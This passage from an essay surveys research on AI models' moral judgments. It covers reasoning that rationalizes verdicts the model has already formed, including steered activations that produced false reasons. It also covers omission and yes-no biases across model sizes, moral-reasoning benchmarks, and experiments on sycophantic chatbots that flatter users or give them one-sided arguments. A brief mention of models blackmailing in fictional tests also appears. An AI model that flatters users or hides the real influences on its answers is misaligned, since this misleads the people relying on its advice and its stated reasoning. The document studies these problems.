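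Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written reasons were false. They may only be incomplete, as any short explanation is. In tests of three small models, by the usual standard, at least 80% of the answers that changed with the hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. But replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the tests, and up to 60% in one, so the reasoning must have contributed something to those answers.

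Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the models mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts for nearly 90% of the questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in data attached to the question. Zaman and Srivastava take the improvement with more attempts as a sign that the missing hints were often mere omissions. That is a fair reading of what the model can produce, but a user who reads only one response may still not see the hint mentioned.

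Their most useful finding is that a hint can change a model's answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Because that reasoning helps to produce the verdict, this is closer to the voter's search for fair criticisms only of studies she dislikes than to simple rationalization. Checking the reasoning for false steps would not expose this in either the model or the voter.

### Verdicts that come before the reasons

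Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small statistical tool that learns to predict something from these numbers. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on three small open-weight models to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. They used only cases where the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, and read the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

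The probes identified motivated cases clearly better than guessing would, but far from perfectly, with an AUC between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%.

This could mean that the model had settled on the hinted answer and then wrote a defence of it. But the probes might instead have detected that the model was unsure. A model with no firm answer is more likely to follow a hint, and a probe could pick up that uncertainty even if the model's reasoning then led it to the hinted answer. Consistent with this, hints changed the models' answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, where a calculation can settle the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test whether the activations their probes relied on caused the switch.

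They also tracked whether a probe could identify which option the hint favoured. In one model, on questions with an expert's hint, the probe was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end. The hint seems to have become important again just before the model answered, although the text never mentioned it.

The experiment closest to moral judgment used no hints. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a social interaction was acceptable and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They used probes to try to predict each final answer before the model began to reason.

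| | Social acceptability | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC before any reasoning | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.688 to 0.878 |
| Change in accuracy when the model reasons first | −1.4 to +2.6 points | −0.2 to +24.2 points |

The models' verdicts on social acceptability were almost completely predictable before they gave any reasons, and reasoning barely changed how often those verdicts were right. Their answers to logic problems were harder to predict, and most of the models did better on these when they reasoned. Haidt would expect something similar of people, who see at once that an act is wrong but have to work through a syllogism. But an early verdict isn't necessarily biased. The models were right about most of the social questions, judged by their human labels, and a person who immediately sees that an act is cruel may be right too.

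Cox and colleagues tested whether these early signals affected the answer by changing the model's activations while it was writing, pushing them toward "yes" or "no". This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large changes in a random direction did. The model's written reasons then changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged a sentence about him to be plausible. In other cases, a model listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

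Those reasons look like clear rationalization, but the experimenters forced the verdict. They also kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly, whatever verdict the model had reached earlier. Reasoning could also still change a verdict despite the early signals. On another of the tasks, which asked whether a statement contained an anachronism, replacing the model's reasoning with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model.

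Models trained to reason at length may work differently. Cox and colleagues tested one and could sometimes predict its answers, but had little success changing them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that had to choose whether to use an external tool. They could predict the choice before the reasoning began, and altering the activations reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought often justified the new choice.

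Question difficulty seems to matter more than the type of model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On exam questions that mainly required recall, probes could identify the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning early and asking for an answer gave the same result. On graduate-level science questions that needed several steps, early predictions were close to chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The models reconsidered or changed course almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the predicted answer, so the hesitation was not merely performed.

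Training also affects when a model's decision becomes predictable. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways for a model to decide whether to intervene. When the model answered directly, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly from the prompt (AUC 0.997). When the model was trained to reason, its decision was hardly more predictable from its activations than from the text for most of the reasoning. It became clear only near the end (AUC 0.976).

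Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model's activations just before it writes a word must contain the information needed to write it. In an invented reasoning task, a probe that read one model's activations just before it mentioned a wrong option identified that option 96.6% of the time. The probe identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance. A researcher who expected to find a settled decision could have mistaken the upcoming word for that decision. The problem isn't universal, since the final answer was easier to read than the next option with a different model, task and probe. It is probably less serious for probes that read the activations before any reasoning, when the model isn't yet about to name an answer.

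Most of the models in these experiments are smaller or older than the ones people now consult, and none of the probe studies used a question as divisive as the death penalty. Still, the voter's question involves both kinds of task. A model may need its reasoning to work through conflicting figures on deterrence, and she can check the steps. But if she asks whether the state may kill a murderer, the model may be able to answer before it writes any reasons. The reasons it then gives could be good, and she should judge them as arguments, but she shouldn't assume that the model would have changed its answer if they had been bad.

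## Do more capable models make better moral judgments?

The voter might hope for a better moral judgment from a more capable model. Improvement could mean giving better reasons, or giving verdicts that depend less on things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question. A model could improve in one way without the other, so a single score can't measure both. Researchers have compared larger models with smaller ones, newer models with older ones, and the same model with more or less reasoning before its answer.

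### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Suppose the voter's state has the death penalty for murder, and she asks a model whether to abolish it. Someone in a state without the death penalty asks the same model whether to introduce it. If the model answers "no" to both, its answers support executions in one state and oppose them in the other. The disruption of changing a settled law might justify both answers, but the merits of execution itself could not.

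In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

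On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only meant carrying on as before. Looking only at the average of the two versions would make the models seem more altruistic than people.

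The models also had a yes-no bias: they tended to answer "no" even when rewording had reversed what "no" meant. In one study, Cheung and colleagues used everyday conflicts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked both about doing something and about not doing it. People's answers showed a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

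Both biases are closer to a failed swap test. They aren't a slant towards a congenial conclusion, because "no" suits different people in different questions. Omission bias, unlike the yes-no bias, can also be defended as a moral position. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who holds a strong version of that view might refuse to intervene in either version of a dilemma.

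### Larger and newer models

All four of those models are now old. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether omission bias shrinks as models grow. In one of its dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's go-ahead. In the second version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, whereas a model that answers "yes" to one version and "no" to the other favours the same outcome in both.

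The next table gives the results for 218 such pairs. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model and size | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
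| Qwen 3.5, 27 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |

The larger model was more consistent in every family, which is good evidence that something about larger models reduces this bias. But three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the larger models may have had different training. A model with a low rate of omission bias can also still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both versions only 6.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models tested, but it answered "yes" to both 22.7% of the time, which is just as inconsistent.

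The rates come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas as a follower of each of five ethical theories, then kept the dilemmas on which at least two of these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models showed omission bias on about 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with 17% of a random sample from the whole pool. Five further frontier models also showed more omission bias on the selected dilemmas than on random ones, so they still had the bias.

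Asking models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it, reduced omission bias on average, but two other reasoning instructions increased it. One told the model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, a remedy that psychologists proposed for human bias in the 1980s. The other told it to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has given a first answer in favour of inaction, its later reasoning may rationalize that answer. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why the order of the steps mattered. The two instructions that reduced omission bias also made models answer "yes" to both versions of a dilemma more often.

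*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested much newer models on 20 dilemmas. The study ran 1.35 million trials across 23 settings, which combined ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with different amounts of reasoning. Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and varied the order and labels of the answers. Every setting showed at least one bias distinguishable from zero, and neither model size nor release date predicted which models had the worst biases.

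Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had the largest overall yes-no bias, at 91% of the maximum possible. Most of this came from favouring the word "no", and the rest from favouring whichever answer came last. When the model reasoned first, the bias fell to about 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no overall yes-no bias, so the usual test of reversing the question would have suggested it was unbiased. But it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were labelled A and B. That tendency was 42% of the maximum with no reasoning and 22% at the highest reasoning setting tested.

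The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model barely favored one option over the other, and nearly vanished where it strongly favored one. Testing a model only on easy dilemmas could therefore miss large biases on hard ones.

With the most thorough reasoning, all of the biases were small in Claude Opus 5. Its moral positions hardly changed, moving by an average of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. More reasoning made the model's answers more consistent, but any positions that were mistaken before were probably still mistaken.

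Other researchers measure how closely models agree with people. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with people's choices rose slowly with model size, and that extended reasoning also helped, especially in smaller models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models and found that updating a model did not necessarily bring it closer to human judgments.

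Agreement with people is a poor measure of whether a judgment is right. A model that matched the opinions of Virginia's legislators in 1832 would have scored well by defending slavery. Small changes to the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' choices, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

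### Scores for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard test, that scores a model's analysis of a dilemma instead of its verdict. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each case, such as identifying everyone affected, and another language model checks whether an answer meets each one. The reasoning models' final answers scored highest on avoiding harmful outcomes (85.1%) and lowest on reasoning logically (64.9%). Results on general tests, including mathematics and coding, poorly predicted these scores.

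*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis without seeing the list. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task and checked how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list.

| Models | Coverage when writing a list | Score when writing an analysis |
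|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6% to 89.0% | 68.2% to 71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2% to 86.2% | 53.5% to 58.4% |

The small models listed the relevant moral considerations nearly as well as the frontier models did. The gap was larger when the models had to work those considerations into an argument. So the small models seem able to identify what matters in a moral problem, but are worse at using it.

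Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not depend on one particular line of argument. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the gap between the best and worst models fell from 11.7 points to 7.6. Even before the rewriting, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 72.4, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 70.2.

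Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores understated what models can do, but the new scores are not a neutral measure either. Making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet. GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, so two of the scored models helped set the standard. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that nobody has given people the same analysis task, so we can't say whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do.

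A full list of considerations also doesn't show that a model weighs them fairly. The voter could list deterrence and then dismiss every study that found a deterrent effect.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could help people think through moral problems for themselves. They split the task into two steps. The first turns an abstract value, such as the sanctity of life, into a rule for a specific situation, such as a terminally ill patient asking a doctor for help to die. The second decides whether an action follows that rule. Models judged reasoning for each step and also wrote their own.

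Larger models mostly scored higher. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the overall score rose from 39.6 for the smallest model to 62.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then fell to 58.7 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model also scored below the next largest in two of the other three families. The researchers suspect that smaller models had benefited from training on good material written by the largest ones. They did not test models trained to reason at length.

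Human judges, selected from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education, set the standard by rating arguments written by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings to grade new arguments, but it agreed with the judges only 75% of the time. Its approval of 98% of the arguments that one Gemma model wrote for the second step therefore doesn't show that 98% of them were sound.

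These benchmarks measure the quality of reasoning but not whether it favours anyone. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer to measuring both by comparing the same models' moral reasoning across languages. Among 13 models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, larger models could score higher on average, but the gaps between languages did not systematically narrow. In one family, the larger models gained most in Arabic and Hindi, where the smaller ones had been weak, but another family showed a markedly different pattern. The study shows that a model's average score can improve while some users benefit much less than others, though it tests differences in language, not in the conclusions users prefer.

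### Better beliefs, more human preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that greater capability can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. The researchers gave 12 models, released between 2022 and 2024, 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human bias. Ten tested beliefs, for example by checking whether a model ignored sample size. Six tested preferences about risk and time, and an answer to these was counted as rational if it followed expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice.

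In one preference question from Kahneman and Tversky, you receive $1,000, then choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another version, you receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

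The next table shows how the share of rational answers changed with a model's generation and size.

| | Newer compared with older | Larger compared with smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions | +41 points | +24 points |
| Preference questions | −23 points | −33 points |

Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power help models answer statistical questions correctly, while training on human ratings makes the models' preferences more like people's. They did not test either explanation. The preference result comes from only six questions. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability here, because they treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 although it scored slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge.

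None of the preference questions was about morality. Human-like preferences also aren't always a fault in a moral adviser, since expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to care about other people. But changing a choice when only the description changes is hard to defend, and philosophers also did this when a dilemma described people as dying instead of being saved. If the pattern holds for moral questions, a more capable model could give the voter more reliable facts about deterrence and still be as easily swayed as she is by how someone describes an execution.

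Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers on preference questions by about 4 points. On three of those questions, also giving them a summary of the human biases and telling them to avoid those biases made rational answers about 29 points less common than the investor instruction alone.

### Why moral training is a separate matter

A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about what people consider right and wrong. After this stage, it can know which answer a thoughtful person would give and still not give that answer. Developers then train it to behave as they want by rewarding good behaviour in particular situations. The model might learn a general principle from this training, or only a habit that fits those situations. Making the model more capable doesn't determine which it learns.

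In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Since all three came from the same original model, the biases probably came from the chatbot training rather than a lack of ability. Maier told Dolan that this training had followed what the company and its users considered good behaviour. People rating one answer at a time could not have noticed that the model answered "no" to opposite questions.

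Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has found in experiments on older Claude models that some moral training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

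This suggests that models generalize better from reasons and varied examples than from practice on the test. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can hold, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods worked better than others, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general.

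Both concern how a model behaves, but the voter also needs to know how it judges other people's behavior. A model could stop blackmailing people in fictional scenarios and still judge blackmail more leniently when her own party commits it. Similarly, the judges in Kahan's experiment were impartial about legal problems but as divided as the public over climate change.

### Convincing arguments for the wrong verdict

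People often think highly of models' moral advice. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. They also cite Kilov and colleagues, who found that people judged models' moral reasoning to be as good as or better than human reasoning under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant details could shift the models' judgments. Maier warned that answers which "superficially appear compelling" are not necessarily sound.

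A good argument is some evidence for a verdict, but how much depends on whether the model could have argued as well for a bad one. Suppose that 60% of a model's verdicts are sound. These invented figures compare a weak writer with a strong one:

| | Sound verdicts it can argue for convincingly | Unsound verdicts it can argue for convincingly | Chance that a convincingly argued verdict is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
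| Weak writer | 70% | 35% | 75% |
| Strong writer | 90% | 85% | 61% |

The strong writer's arguments convince readers more often, but being convinced should raise their confidence in a verdict only from 60% to 61%. If greater capability also raised the share of the model's verdicts that are sound to 80%, a convincingly argued verdict would be sound 81% of the time. Readers would then be right to trust the model more because its verdicts had improved, not because its arguments were convincing.

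Models can argue for either side. To create plausible mistakes for other models to detect, Galatolo and colleagues had GPT-4o models write one argument that an action satisfied a moral rule and another that the action broke it. Human judges agreed fairly well about which arguments were correct, so careful readers can catch some bad ones. But the judges had a fixed rule to apply, while the voter has to decide which rule to accept, and a skilled writer could help her choose one that suits her.

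*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models' sophisticated moral arguments can fail to match their choices. It classified models' explanations by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. Most adults reason mainly at the fourth stage, where law and social order matter most. Models' explanations clustered at the highest stages, with very little difference between small and large models. Some models gave these explanations for choices typical of a lower stage.

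If the explanations reflected a moral ability that grows with capability, small models should have given less advanced explanations. It seems more likely that models of every size had learned to write in the style of principled moral argument. Philosophers dispute whether reasoning at the higher stages is better, but a mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would be a problem however the stages are ranked.

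Human-like language may add to a model's appeal. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 invented requests to say who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. None of the models refused or explained that it couldn't judge. The larger of two Llama models, which was also slightly newer, used more human-like language than the smaller one and often inferred what people in the story believed or felt. Such language has no bearing on whether a verdict is right, and Ayad and Mitra didn't test whether users found it persuasive.

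### Capability and congeniality together

None of these studies varied both a model's capability and whether the right or preferred answer was congenial to someone. They show what happens as R changes in the equation for the slant, but they can't estimate b3, which measures whether the slant changes with R.

| What the study compared | Did answers or reasoning improve? | Did an irrelevant influence shrink? |
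|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: larger models | Not measured | Yes, omission bias |
| Huang: more reasoning | Not measured | Some biases did |
| *One Model, Many Morals*: larger models | Often | Language gaps, not systematically |
| Galatolo and colleagues: larger models | Yes, except at the top | Not measured |
| Zhu and Lazar: frontier and small models | Yes for analyses, barely for lists | Not measured |
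| Bini and colleagues: newer and larger models | Yes, on beliefs | No, preferences became less rational |

The larger models' resistance to omission bias gives some reason to hope that they would also resist being swayed by a user's preferences, but they could easily resist one and not the other. Inferring which answer involves doing nothing doesn't help a model earn reward. However, a model may have learned in training that people reward answers they like, and a more capable model should be better at working out which answers those are. Young also found that larger models weren't much more likely to acknowledge the hints that had influenced them.

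Factual questions alone may not show whether more capable models make better moral judgments. A model good enough at arithmetic to read every version of the gun-control table correctly will have no measured slant, because it makes no mistakes. But it could still excuse a lie by one party's senator and condemn the same lie by the other's. To find out whether capability reduces that kind of slant, researchers would have to run swap tests like this one on both weaker and stronger models.

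## Does AI advice entrench people's moral views or moderate them?

People already ask language models for moral verdicts. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted personal questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations by whether the user wanted an answer or help in finding one. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants an answer, while someone who asks for the considerations on each side wants help. Users asked for the answer more than 90% of the time when they wanted a moral judgment or wanted to understand themselves or somebody else.

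Personal questions of all kinds made up 38% of the messages in one collection and 18% in the other, though the researchers had filtered most impersonal messages out of the second. They also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots since December 2022. The number of times each person asked a model to judge, decide or write something personal for them more than doubled each year. Their total use grew almost as fast, so these requests did not become a larger share of it. The researchers had recruited people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so these figures don't describe users in general.

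A voter could ask a model whether she is right to oppose the death penalty. A sycophantic model might make her more certain, or it might still raise an objection her friends never mention. The results of three experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on which is more likely.

### Surer of being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is a gap in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean that a model is "49 percent more likely" to affirm a user. The counts are in their 2025 preprint of the same title. On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved of the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and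 the models did so in 87% on average, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The models also approved in 51% of cases where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and in 47% of cases where the user described something potentially harmful. The published 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

Most replies to the requests for advice took no clear position, and the researchers left those out. Counting every reply, all the models disapproved of the user's action less often than people did, at 2% to 7% of the time compared with 19%. The models' approval rates varied much more, from 11% to 40%, compared with 12% for people, so some models approved no more often than people did.

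Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes that Reddit users had judged against the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Participants rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on seven-point scales. The next table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the model took the participant's side.

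| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or neutral wording | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those whose model had sided with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system didn't weaken its effect, and neither did making the reply sound less friendly.

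All these figures compare people whose adviser approved with people whose adviser disapproved. In the live experiment, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. Nobody talked to a neutral adviser or thought the conflict over alone. The one-point difference could therefore have come from approval making people more sure of themselves, criticism making them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found people often took them as approval.

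The live experiment also can't show that the surer participants were mistaken, because the researchers had asked for conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either person. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving model may have persuaded them to apologise anyway. But the approving model gave poor advice whoever was right, since fewer than 10% of its replies suggested considering the other person's point of view. Its behaviour was also fairly realistic. GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations without the approving model's instructions.

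Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar for politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots changed attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, and their validation of users mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot that presented one-sided facts without validating users would probably still make them more certain.

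### Closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from an existing set of 30. Eight of the 30 were moral, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger or how much of a contest winner's prize to pass to the loser. Others involved investing, saving or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away or after a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

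The researchers estimated the effect with this equation:

Choice = α + β0·LeanUp + β1·T·LeanUp + β2·T·LeanDown + ε

LeanUp is 1 for someone leaning towards the higher choice, such as a larger gift, and LeanDown is 1 for someone leaning towards the lower one. T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot, α is the average choice of people leaning down who didn't talk to it, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. β0 is the gap between people leaning up and people leaning down without a chat, and the chat changes that gap by β1 − β2. If sycophancy entrenches people's views, β1 − β2 should be positive.

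Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It lowered choices by 0.11 among people who were leaning up and raised them by 0.10 among people who were leaning down. On tasks with a right answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The ordinary chatbot did this despite being sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it, but 38% of the arguments it raised were not on the participant's side. In one conversation, a participant was inclined to put little into a fund that would grow and then be split equally among three people. The chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting but pointed out that the group as a whole would gain from contributions, and the participant put in $1.61 of a possible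 $3. Another participant with the same inclination talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and gave no reason to contribute. That participant put in nothing. Two conversations out of 10,000 prove little, but the first shows how a chatbot can lean towards the user and still tell them something they hadn't considered.

Conlon and Schwardmann report that moral tasks did not differ significantly from the others, but this is weak evidence about moral choices. On a slightly different measure, which used people's certainty for the three yes-or-no tasks, the gap closed by 0.07 standard deviations on moral tasks and 0.16 on the rest. The moral figure has a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could be anything from a slight divergence to a substantial convergence. The experiment provides no evidence that ordinary chatbots drive people apart on moral questions, but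 it doesn't establish that they bring people together.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence. The chatbot told to build confidence was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it favoured the participant's leaning. It closed the gap by only 0.03, not significantly different from zero. It also made people on opposite sides more confident that the best choice lay on their own side, widening the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat.

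Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Few expected the ordinary chatbot to bring people's choices closer together, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push them further apart. The researchers acknowledge that asking about sycophancy first may have encouraged that prediction.

The result could become outdated if newer models flatter people more, so the researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not risen since 2024. Participants didn't seem to want more sycophancy either, since they rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval, but their participants chose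 between approval and criticism. People may like an adviser who is broadly on their side without wanting one who agrees with everything.

### £97 and a charity

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5 with human advisers in the same position. Participants making the decision were entered in a lottery for £97 and chose how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

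| Adviser | Average donation | Share of conversations that affirmed the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | £25.80 | 87% |
| Another person | £28.30 | 47% |
| None | £30.40 | |

None of the differences in donations between groups was statistically significant. But people who talked to the model gave £4.60 less on average than people who had no advice, with a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment can't rule out that the model made people noticeably less generous.

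Participants noticed that the model agreed with them more than human advisers did, but still rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. People who thought their adviser had agreed with them also tended to see the adviser as less manipulative. Advice can evidently be convincing without changing what someone does, perhaps because it often recommends what they already planned to do.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 of 20 trials. When it advised participants, it suggested giving £37 on average, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested. The researchers conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. The model's own decision therefore did not predict its advice. Most studies of models' moral judgments ask only what the model itself would do, so they may be a poor guide to what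 the voter would hear in a conversation.

The average donation could have stayed the same while generous people became more generous and others less so, so it doesn't directly show whether advice entrenched anyone's view. People who received advice gave a provisional figure beforehand, which closely predicted their final donation. Only five changed their donation by more than £50. Most seem to have stayed near their provisional figure, although the group without advice gave no such figure for comparison.

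### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Comparison | What people reported or did | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | A disapproving model | Feelings and intentions | Their own quarrel |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots | Attitudes | Political topics |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices, mostly with money at stake | Set tasks |
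| Maier and colleagues | A human adviser, or no advice | A choice with money at stake | A set task |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies make the same comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, but neither chatbot left people further apart than they would have been without any advice. If the study had left out the people who didn't chat, Conlon and Schwardmann might have concluded that sycophancy entrenches people's views, which would agree with Cheng and colleagues. They add that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, only of chatbots made especially agreeable or disagreeable.

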